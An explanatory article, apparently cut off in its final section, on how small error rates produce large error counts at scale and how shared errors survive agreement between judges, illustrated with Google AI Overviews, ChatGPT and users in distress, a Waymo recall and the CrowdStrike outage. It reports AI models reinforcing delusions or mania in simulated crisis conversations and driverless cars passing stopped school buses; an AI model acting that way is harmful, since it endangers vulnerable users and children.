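# How rare errors add up in systems used millions of times, and why agreement between experts does not remove them

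## Error rates, shared errors and agreement: the basic ideas

Anyone who relies on a great many decisions can guard against wrong ones by using a decision-maker who seldom errs or by getting a second opinion. How well either works is a question of probability, which several fields have studied more or less separately. Reliability engineers study how machines and programs fail. Mathematicians and political theorists have argued since Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 about when a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. More recently, researchers who use AI models to check other AI models have run into the same problems.

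Suppose a system answers ten million yes-or-no questions a day, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. Three checkers judge every case, and each is wrong on one case in a thousand, whether the right answer is yes or no. If all three agree, their answer becomes the decision. If they disagree, the case gets a closer examination, which we assume always finds the right answer. So a wrong decision stands only when all three checkers are wrong about the same case.

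One checker working alone would make about ten thousand wrong decisions a day. We can't tell how much the checkers' agreement reduces that number, because the description gives how often each checker errs but not how often all three err on the same case. Two systems that fit the description equally well could differ enormously in how often this happens. A *judge* is anything that gives a verdict, such as an expert, a program or an AI model. A *panel* is several judges who give verdicts on the same case. The *joint failure rate*, c, is the share of cases on which every member of a panel is wrong.

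### Error rate and expected number

The *error rate*, p, is the probability that the system makes a wrong decision on a case drawn from those it meets in use. Probability here means a long-run share. For example, a fair die shows a six with probability 1/6 because about a sixth of the throws in a long series come up six.

A system's error rate depends on the cases it actually meets. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, represent all the inputs a program could receive as points in a space, some of which make it fail. The program's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of meeting those failure-causing inputs. If the mix of inputs changes, the failure probability changes too, even if the program stays the same. For example, a program that mishandles every case dated 29 February and no others has an error rate of 1 in 1,461 over four years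 of evenly spread work. Its error rate is zero in March and 1 on 29 February.

If a system makes N decisions in some period, each with error rate p, the *expected number of errors* is Np. In 600 throws of a die, the expected number of sixes is 100, though a particular run may well give 91 or 108. The expected number is an average, so it need not be a possible count. For example, ten decisions at an error rate of one in a thousand give an expected 0.01 errors. If errors rarely occur together, about one in a hundred such batches contains an error.

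### Slips and systematic errors

Suppose a checker gets a case wrong, then sees the same case a month later without being told it is a repeat. If the mistake was a *random slip*, the checker will probably get the case right this time. If it was a *systematic error*, the checker will make it again, because whatever caused it is still there.

The distinction between random and systematic error comes from the science of measurement. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's standard vocabulary, defines random error as the part that "varies in an unpredictable manner" when one repeats the measurement. Systematic error is the rest, the part that would remain after averaging over endless repetitions. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate it with teams at a shooting arcade, each sharing one rifle. One team's five shots all land off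 target in the same area, and a sixth would probably land there too. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, call such a cluster of misses a shared error. Here, *shared error* means the same mistake made by several judges, or by every copy of one system, for a common reason, such as a bent sight on the team's rifle.

Software makes the idea of a systematic error look puzzling. If a program fails on a given input every time until somebody repairs it, what is left for probability to describe? The answer of Littlewood and colleagues is that the uncertainty lies in which input arrives next. The fault is deterministic and the sequence of failures is still random. (They add that even software faults can be hard to reproduce, since some depend on conditions nobody thought to record, such as what else the computer was doing.)

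An error rate is an average, and the risk can be much higher in some cases than in others. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems around machine learning, gives the example of a driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently fails to recognise people in wheelchairs. The average error rate is correct, but it greatly understates the risk to someone in a wheelchair on the track.

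Human errors seem to be partly random and partly systematic. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months on pairs of prints they had already judged, without telling them so. A false exclusion is the mistake of declaring that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. On the first test, these examiners made false exclusions on 8.8 percent of the pairs where that was possible. When they were retested on 226 of these mistakes, they repeated 68, or 30 percent. About 9 percent would have recurred if the mistakes were random and equally likely for every examiner and pair, and all of them would have recurred if they were purely systematic. The prints themselves don't account for all of the excess over 9 percent, because some examiners made many more false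 exclusions than others and would be more likely to err on any pair.

The same data suggest that a different examiner would have made the same mistake on the same prints an estimated 19 percent of the time. That is less than 30 percent but about twice 8.8 percent, so some of what misled the first examiner was probably in the prints themselves and could also mislead the second.

Examiners made the opposite error, matching prints from different fingers, six times on the first test, but never twice on the same pair. The researchers could retest four of these errors, and none recurred. Four is a very small sample, but *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), which reports a later test of 156 examiners, also found no false match that a second examiner reproduced. In that test, more than one examiner made 15 percent of the false exclusions. Even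 within a single profession, then, some types of mistake can be largely individual while others are partly shared.

### Independence given the truth

Two events are independent when the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. The rolls of two dice are the usual example. Good judges' verdicts are not independent, and we would not want them to be.

Suppose two doctors read the same 200 X-rays, of which 100 show a fracture. (The share of cases with the condition, here one half, is the *base rate*.) Each doctor misses 10 of the 100 fractures and reports a fracture in 10 of the 100 sound bones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second doctor misses one of the 10 fractures the first misses, which is her usual rate, and repeats one of the first doctor's 10 false alarms. Their verdicts are still closely related, because both depend on whether the bone is broken. The second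 doctor reports a fracture in half of all the X-rays, but in 82 of the 100 where the first reports one.

The useful idea is therefore independence *given the truth*. Judges make *independent errors* if, for any given right answer, one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely.

Judges who never confer do not necessarily err independently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't remove causes that affect both voters, such as a misleading witness both have heard, a method both learned in training, or heat and noise in the room. If one voter errs, it is more likely that such a cause was present and that others erred too. The same problem arises in engineering. When two teams write a program separately, people tend to call the versions independent. Littlewood and colleagues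 criticize this "profligate" use of the word, because versions written separately may still not fail independently.

*Correlation* puts a number on the departure from independence. Score each judge 1 on a case if wrong and 0 if right. The *correlation between judges*, ρ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two columns of scores. For two judges with the same error rate p it comes to

ρ = (c − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

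where c is the share of cases on which both are wrong and p² is what that share would be by chance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this measure, in a form that allows for unequal error rates, for pairs of AI models that judge the same claims. The two doctors each misread 20 of the 200 X-rays, so p is 0.1. If they are both wrong on two X-rays, c is 0.01 and ρ is 0. Eleven joint mistakes give ρ = 0.5, and twenty give ρ = 1. With no joint mistakes at all ρ is slightly negative, about −0.11. Only judges with equal error rates can reach 1, since a doctor who makes twenty mistakes cannot share all of them with a doctor who makes ten.

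When judges' errors are correlated, a panel reduces random error only as much as a smaller panel of judges with independent errors would. The size of that smaller panel is the *effective number of judges*.

Whether errors count as independent also depends on what is held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independent opinion, and which one applies depends on factors such as the evidence people share. An experiment with AI models shows how much two notions can differ. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 rough-estimation questions to 15 small and medium-sized models and collected about 350 answers from each model to each question. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder specific to that answer. The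 remainders of two answers from the same model were practically uncorrelated, so the answers count as independent when the question is held fixed.

The pattern reverses across questions. Two answers from the same model had errors correlated at 0.906, and two answers from different models at 0.591, because the models tended to be far off on the same questions. Both patterns are real, but the one across questions applies to a system that takes cases as they come. "Given the truth" therefore means that only the right answer is held fixed, not everything else that makes a case easy or hard.

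### Two kinds of dependence

So far the dependence has been between several judges' errors on one case. One judge's errors on different cases can also depend on each other, and the two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse, partly because people call both "correlated errors". A grid can show the difference, with a row for each case, a column for each judge, and a mark wherever a judge is wrong. *Correlation between judges* means that marks tend to fall together in the same row, while *correlation between decisions* means that they bunch together down a column.

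The next table shows that either can occur without the other. In every row, two checkers each make four mistakes in 1,000 cases, so all the error rates are the same.

| Checker A is wrong on cases | Checker B is wrong on cases | Do one checker's errors bunch? | Do the two err together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112, 371, 640, 905 | 58, 290, 533, 871 | no | no |
| 112, 371, 640, 905 | 112, 371, 640, 905 | no | yes |
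| 401 to 404 | 777 to 780 | yes | no |
| 401 to 404 | 401 to 404 | yes | yes |

Failures can bunch together because successive inputs are often similar. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, point out that the inputs to a control system change gradually, so a program that fails on one reading is likely to fail on the next. Where a program responds to requests, similar requests tend to arrive close together. In their model, the chance of failure depends on whether the previous run failed, and the correlation between successive runs is the chance of failure after a failure minus the chance of failure after a success. A program that fails on 20 percent of runs after a failure and 0.08 percent after a success has an overall error rate of almost exactly one in a thousand and a correlation of about 0.2. Another program could have the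 same error rate with no bunching. Littlewood and colleagues also expect failures on successive inputs to be positively correlated, but know of no simple way to estimate how strongly.

Correlation between decisions affects whether errors are spread out over time or come in bursts, while correlation between judges affects how many errors get past the checkers. One cause can produce both. For example, a new type of fraud might appear on a Tuesday and fool all three checkers until Friday. This may be why people so often use one name for both kinds of correlation.

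### Agreement and correctness

Anyone can tell whether experts agree by reading their verdicts, but checking whether those verdicts are correct requires knowing the right answer from another source.

How often two experts agree can reveal little about how often they are both wrong. Suppose that in each of two clinics, two doctors read the same 1,000 scans and agree on 980. In the first clinic, each doctor makes ten mistakes, all on different scans, so every verdict they agree on is right. In the second, each doctor makes ten mistakes alone, and both misread another 100 scans in the same way. A manager who saw only the verdicts could not tell the clinics apart, because both have 98 percent agreement, but about a tenth of the agreed verdicts in the second clinic are wrong.

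Gorbett and colleagues use the term *false agreement* for when two AI models accept the same false claim. People who investigate only disagreements won't check these cases. If two judges both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, they must agree. With more possible answers, they might disagree and so reveal an error, but people can't rely on that. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), AI models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

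A judge can also agree with itself. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which students asked AI models each of a set of graduate-level science questions fifty times. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have long overtaken, often gave the same answer at least forty times out of fifty. In those cases, the answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. A few of the questions seem to have faulty answer keys, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. Even so, repetition exposed the model's occasional slips, but its systematic errors could be mistaken for confident answers.

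The faulty keys raise a further difficulty, which is where the right answers come from. Researchers know which finger made which print when the fingerprints are collected under controlled conditions. Nobody has comparable knowledge of whether a smudged print contains enough detail to justify any conclusion, so Ulery and colleagues rely on the examiners' collective judgement for that question. They probably had no alternative, but if all the examiners made the same mistake about a print, that mistake would count as the right answer.

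## From a small error rate to a large number of wrong decisions

Suppose the right answers are settled and a checker working alone errs on one case in a thousand. At ten million cases a day, the expected number of errors is Np = 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 a day, or about one every nine seconds. This calculation is correct no matter how the errors depend on one another, which many people don't expect.

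### Why Np does not require independence

If each wrong decision is scored 1 and each right decision 0, the number of errors in a day is the sum of that day's scores. A decision with error rate p has an average score of p, because it scores 1 in a share p of cases and 0 in the rest. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so N decisions with error rate p produce Np errors on average.

The rule about sums holds even when the scores are linked. Suppose a system makes two decisions a day, and each goes wrong on 10 days in 1,000. If both go wrong on the same days, the system makes two errors on each of 10 days. If they go wrong on different days, it makes one error on each of 20 days. The total is 20 errors either way.

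In an extreme case, a checker might be right about everything for 999 days and wrong about everything on the thousandth. It would still average 10,000 errors a day, though no single day would have 10,000 errors. Dependence between errors can greatly change how far the daily count is from Np, but it does not change the average.

The error rate can also vary from case to case. If nine million of the day's cases are easy, with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, they produce 900 errors. If the other million are hard, with an error rate of 91 in 10,000, they produce 9,100. The total is again 10,000 and the average error rate is again one in a thousand, but a tenth of the cases account for about nine-tenths of the errors. Applying the error rate for hard cases to all ten million would give an estimate of 91,000 errors, which is far too high.

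### The chance of at least one error

Sometimes the chance of making any error at all matters more than the average number of errors. A single wrong decision to open a dam's floodgates could drown a village, so the operators want to know how likely they are to make even one.

If errors are independent, this is easy to work out. One decision is right with probability 1 − p, and all N are right with probability (1 − p)^N. Otherwise there is at least one error, so the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The results for an error rate of one in a million are:

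| Number of decisions | Expected number of errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A one-in-a-million error is not certain to occur in a million uses, even though the expected number of errors is exactly 1, because some batches of a million contain several errors and others contain none. About 37 percent have no errors, another 37 percent have one, and 26 percent have two or more. While the expected number of errors, Np, is well below 1, the chance of at least one error is almost the same as Np. As Np increases further, the chance rises more slowly towards certainty.

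The checker in the running example, with its error rate of one in a thousand, has an even chance of making its first mistake within 693 cases. At ten million cases a day, it gets through that many in six seconds.

Unlike Np, this formula can be very inaccurate when errors are dependent. The program that fails only on 29 February has a long-run error rate of 1 in 1,461. If it handles 10,000 cases a day, the formula gives a 99.9 percent chance of at least one error on a randomly chosen day. The true chance is 1 in 1,461, or 0.07 percent, because all the errors fall on 29 February.

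If errors are not independent, the chance of at least one can be anywhere between p and Np, or between p and 1 if Np is more than 1. For example, if the expected number of wrong floodgate openings over a dam's lifetime is 0.001, the chance of at least one is at most 0.001, however the errors are related.

### Rate, count and severity

Using a system more often increases the number of errors but not the error rate. The checker errs on one case in a thousand whether it judges ten cases a day or ten million, and a customer waiting for a payment to clear faces the same risk either way. So 10,000 wrong decisions a day do not by themselves show that the checker is bad, since clerks doing the same work might make 30,000.

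That objection is a good one, but it compares the clerks and the checker at the same N, and automation often raises N because each decision costs less. Suppose the clerks used to examine a million payments a day, erred on three in a thousand, and let another nine million through unchecked. They made 3,000 wrong decisions a day, while the automatic checker, which examines all ten million, makes 10,000. Whether customers are better off depends on the nine million payments that used to go unchecked, where the checker now catches frauds that went undetected but also blocks honest payments that nobody would have stopped before.

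Someone choosing between two ways of doing a fixed amount of work, or deciding how far to trust a single answer, should look at the error rate. The number of errors matters to whoever has to deal with the consequences. A bank that wrongly blocks 10,000 payments a day needs enough staff to handle 10,000 complaints, however many payments it processes correctly.

Neither measure is enough when some errors do much more harm than others. A system that makes 10,000 errors a day, each costing $1, does $10,000 of damage a day, while one that makes only 100 errors a day, each costing $1,000, does $100,000. The expected harm is the expected number of each kind of error times the harm one such error does, summed over all kinds. Like Np, this calculation does not require the errors to be independent.

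### Rare conditions and false alarms

An error rate can also mislead when a system is used to detect something rare. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test flags 99 percent of the people who have it and clears 99 percent of those who don't. If a patient tests positive, how likely is the patient to have the disease?

Of a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are healthy, and the test wrongly flags 1 percent of them, or 9,999 people. So the test flags 10,098 people in total, and just under 1 percent of them have the disease.

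In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of true cases that the test flags and f the share of healthy people it flags by mistake, then

share of alarms that are true = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

When the base rate b is small, the share of alarms that are true depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate f. A test that caught all 100 sick people, instead of 99, would still give about 100 false alarms for every true one. To make half the alarms true, the test would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 healthy people to about 1 in 10,000, the same as the base rate.

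The positive result is still informative because it raises the patient's chance of having the disease from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. That justifies a closer examination but hardly an operation. The error rate is a poor measure of the test's usefulness. The test makes 10,000 errors in a million people, while a doctor who simply called everyone healthy would make only 100 but would miss every sick person.

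The payment checker has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, or 1,000 a day. The checker catches 999 of these and misses one, but it also blocks 9,999 honest payments. Nearly all of its 10,000 daily errors are therefore false alarms, and only about 9 percent of the payments it blocks are fraudulent.

### Google's AI Overviews

In 2024 Google began to show AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of its search results. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports a test that the Times commissioned from the AI start-up Oumi. Oumi asked Google 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that OpenAI built to test AI models. The Overviews were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer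 model, Gemini 3. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so the article concluded that it gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is 51 million. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten and reported more than 57 million. Both figures are based on every search producing an Overview, but Ortiz points out in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that many don't. When a search returned no Overview, Oumi's program waited and tried again, up to several times, and it graded only the Overviews it obtained. The 9 percent is therefore a share of Overviews, so N should be the number of Overviews, not searches.

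Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of all searches produce one, which halves the result to 616 million wrong answers a day. Measured shares vary widely. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives estimates from two web-analytics firms for July 2026, 43 percent from Similarweb and 48 percent from Semrush. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview on 13.7 percent of them. At the other end, EMARKETER's *Post-purchase searches top Google AI Overview rates across the funnel* reports 86.7 percent in a sample of commercial searches. With the error rate held at 9 percent, the choice of share alone changes the answer sevenfold:

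| Share of searches with an Overview | Origin of the share | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | no allowance for searches without one | 51 million |
| 86.7% | commercial searches (EMARKETER) | 45 million |
| 50% | assumption (Chandler) | 26 million |
| 48% | Semrush (Search Engine Roundtable) | 25 million |
| 43% | Similarweb (Search Engine Roundtable) | 22 million |
| 13.7% | trending searches (Xu and colleagues) | 7 million |

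Some of the spread is due to timing, because Google has been showing Overviews more often. Much of the rest is probably due to differences in the mix of searches. In the sample of Xu and colleagues, 64.7 percent of searches that began with a question word produced an Overview, against 9.5 percent of the others. Only about 8 percent of the sample were questions, and half of all searches were about sports. If a third had been questions, the overall share would have been about 28 percent, twice as high, even if Google had treated each search the same way. Fortune (2025) reported a similar contrast from an earlier study, which found Overviews on 60 percent of question searches and 8 percent of searches of one or two words.

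The number of searches is the least uncertain part of the calculation. Google (2025) put it at more than five trillion a year, and Daily Tribune's *Google supercharges search and ads* (2026) repeats the figure and reports that the number is still growing.

Google objected to the error rate instead. Its spokesperson said that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and its questions do not resemble what people search for. Google also complained to Ortiz that the study used one AI to grade another.

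Oumi fairly replies that Gemini models' scores differ by only about three percentage points between the original benchmark and the corrected version Google prefers, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. This suggests that faulty answers in the benchmark are not the main source of the 9 percent error rate. Three points would still matter, because if the true rate were 6 percent, the count of wrong answers would fall by a third.

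The reply does not address the complaint about what people search for, because the corrected version consists of the same kind of question. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. This makes the benchmark harder, so 9 percent is probably too high an error rate for ordinary searches. If so, applying it to all Overviews is the same mistake as applying the error rate of the hard payments to all ten million.

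Using an AI grader is reasonable for thousands of answers, but its mistakes need attention because wrong Overviews are the minority. Suppose 7 percent of Overviews are wrong and the grader mismarks 2 percent of answers, right and wrong alike. It passes 0.14 of the 7 wrong answers in every hundred and fails 1.86 of the 93 right ones, so the measured error rate is 8.7 percent. Oumi checked small samples by hand and allowed for such errors in its estimates. (Press reports named Oumi's own model, HallOumi, as the grader. By Oumi's account, OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether answers were correct, and a newer version of HallOumi judged whether the cited sources supported them.)

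The 9 percent figure may also be too low. Oumi counted an Overview as correct if it answered the question, even if it also contained false statements. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes one that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. If every false statement counts as an error, the error rate on these questions is higher than 9 percent.

Nobody has measured how often the Overviews people actually see are wrong, which is the error rate the calculation needs. Even so, the number of errors must be large. If only 13.7 percent of searches produced an Overview and only 1 percent of those were wrong, there would be about 780,000 wrong answers an hour, or nearly 19 million a day. "Tens of millions an hour" may be right, but only if Overviews appear in a high share of searches and their error rate is close to the benchmark's.

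In a newer study, Xu and colleagues split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and used an AI model to compare each claim with the pages that the Overview cited. The pages failed to support 11.0 percent of the claims. They contradicted 2.7 percent, gave conflicting evidence on 1.4 percent and did not address 7.0 percent. These figures do not measure how many claims are false, because a cited page can omit a true claim or support a false one.

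Oumi also checked claims against sources and found a third of them unsupported, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. The two studies used different questions. Oumi also compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues searched the whole page, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page would count as unsupported only in Oumi's study.

The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or Overviews. Overviews contained about thirteen claims each, on average, and 11 percent of claims were unsupported. If unsupported claims occurred independently, 78 percent of Overviews (1 − 0.89^13) would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because unsupported claims are likely to cluster in the worse Overviews, but it could still be far higher than 11 percent.

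These figures do not show whether Overviews leave people worse informed. The Decoder notes that the study did not compare Overviews with ordinary search results, which contain mistakes too. That comparison would need error rates on the same questions with and without Overviews, although David Bader, a data scientist whom Ortiz interviewed, holds that the number to worry about "is not the accuracy rate, it is the scale". The number of wrong answers cannot be used to tell a good source from a poor one, because at this scale even a source that was right 99.9 percent of the time would give billions of wrong answers a year.

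It would also have to consider which errors do harm. In one of the Times article's examples, an Overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986, a mistake that would harm few people. Errors on medical questions are more serious, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) reports Overviews on about 60 percent of health searches, against about 5 percent for breaking news. An error rate for health searches alone would be more useful than another estimate of the total.

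The 91 percent figure is also out of date, because the product has changed. Google released Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, and by the time of Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) it had combined Overviews with AI Mode, its conversational search.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

Readers could easily mistake another set of published figures for error counts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, though the groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the numbers at 560,000 and 1.2 million people. (Futurism gave 2.4 million for suicidal thoughts. That is twice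 what the multiplication yields, perhaps because it included a further 0.15 percent who showed signs of emotional attachment to the chatbot.)

These multiplications are correct, but they do not count errors. The 0.15 percent is a base rate that measures how common a situation is among users, and it would be the same if ChatGPT handled every such conversation perfectly. Estimating the number of bad responses would require multiplying the number of these conversations by the share that go wrong.

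OpenAI reports how its model performed in such conversations, but the result can't be used to estimate weekly failures. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader judged 91 percent of the new model's responses acceptable. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 1.2 million by the remaining 9 percent and report 108,000 failures a week, just as it would be to apply the SimpleQA error rate to Google's searches.

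OpenAI estimates that an update cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm in real conversations by 65 percent. It doesn't give the original rate, so readers can't calculate how many unsatisfactory responses remain. What counts as unsatisfactory is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of how AI models respond to users in crisis, based on over 50,000 simulated conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model. Several older models, including GPT-4o, did so in 69 to 82 percent. Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult cases, so these error rates cannot simply be multiplied by 560,000 either.

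The prevalence figures are also vulnerable to false alarms. Suppose the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is 0.07 percent, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. Among 800 million people, it would flag 560,000 correctly and about 800,000 by mistake. Counting the flags would give a prevalence of 0.17 percent, more than double the true share, even though the detector classifies about 99.9 percent of users correctly. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the people in distress. OpenAI describes this trade-off and says that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers.

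The share also depends on whether one counts people or messages. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of weekly users but only 0.01 percent of messages. A user who sends many messages has many chances to be counted, just as a system that makes many decisions has many chances to err. If each message with such signs came from a different user, an average of seven messages per user per week would explain the difference. If the average is higher, some users must have sent more than one such message.

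In April 2026, Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026) repeated the October 2025 estimates with a caution that they may be imprecise. OpenAI expects its estimates to change as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. A later figure twice as high could mean that more users were in distress, or only that the detector had become more sensitive.

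## What changes when all copies share the same flaw

Although dependence between errors does not change their expected number, it does change how they fall, both over time and over people.

### How far the daily count strays from the average

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one day's count and the average. Its square, the variance, is easier to calculate. If each wrong decision again scores 1 and each right one 0, a single decision's score has variance p(1 − p). When errors are independent, the variances of all N decisions add up to Np(1 − p). For ten million decisions at an error rate of one in a thousand, the variance is 9,990, so the standard deviation is about 100. On about 95 days in 100, the count will be between 9,800 and 10,200.

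If errors tend to occur together, every pair of decisions adds to the variance. Let r be the correlation between decisions, averaged over all pairs of cases the system decides in a day. Each decision can pair with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds r times p(1 − p). The total is

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

Because N − 1 is nearly ten million here, even a tiny correlation has a large effect:

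| Correlation between decisions (r) | Average errors a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.0000001 | 10,000 | 141 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 3,160 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 31,600 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 316,000 |

A standard deviation of 31,600 is about three times the average, and since a count can't fall below zero, most days must have fewer errors than average and a few must have far more. For example, a system that makes no errors on ten days out of eleven and 110,000 on the other has a correlation of about 0.01. With a correlation of 1, the system makes no errors on 999 days in 1,000 and ten million on the remaining day.

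Short bursts of errors matter much less. The program described earlier, which fails on 20 percent of runs that immediately follow a failure, has a correlation of 0.2 between one run and the next. But the correlation fades within a few runs, so its average over all pairs of runs in a day is almost zero, and the standard deviation rises only from 100 to about 122. A large r requires something that affects a substantial part of the day's decisions together, such as a bad update.

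As the number of decisions grows, the daily error count varies less relative to its average if errors are independent, but not if they are correlated. For independent errors, the standard deviation is 10 percent of the average at 100,000 decisions a day and 1 percent at ten million. With a correlation between errors of r = 0.01, the standard deviation is about three times the average at either volume.

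How errors are spread over time matters when the harm from each one depends on what else goes wrong that day. In that case, multiplying the number of errors by the harm of a single error gives the wrong total. A bank with enough staff for 10,000 complaints a day can handle independent errors. If the errors all come on one day in eleven, the same staff have no complaints to handle for ten days and then face eleven days' work at once.

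### Every copy mishandles the same situation

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it produced a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

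This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo listed 3,067 vehicles and estimated that 100 percent of them had the defect. Every copy of a program has the same fault. Recalls of mechanical parts often give a lower percentage because only some parts in a batch are bad.

Waymo knew of no collisions from this behaviour and of 12 traffic citations, all between late September and mid-November 2025. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week, so they received less than one citation per million miles. That figure makes the error sound rarer than it was, because the relevant rate is the share of encounters with stopped school buses that went wrong. The filing does not give that rate.

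A shared flaw of this kind need not make the daily count erratic, because the cars meet school buses one at a time. But when the company releases the software, either every car gets the fault or none does, so a single error is strong evidence about the whole fleet. One human driver's error would be much weaker evidence about other drivers. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation, cites one incident, in which a car in Atlanta drove around a bus while children were getting off. The regulator concluded from the fleet's mileage and its discussions with Waymo that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

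Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December, but its cars kept passing school buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest just two days before the district's statement. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the repair was complete.

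The repair may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and a year had passed since the repair. If the regulator's count covers that whole year, an unchanged rate would put about six-sevenths of the incidents after the repair, so a bare majority would mean the rate had fallen. Changes in mileage and school holidays complicate the comparison. The regulator has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging if true, although a car can break the law without receiving a citation.

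Removing one shared flaw does not remove other causes of the same error, and at least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigators. The car sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

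Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company's cars have "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". That may well be right, and it reflects the safety of the whole fleet better than the school-bus violations do. It is less useful to a parent at a bus stop, because a fleet with a low average crash rate can still have a consistent fault in one situation.

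### Every copy fails at the same moment

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new methods of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out an update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the update reached enough computers to disrupt airports and businesses around the world. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers.

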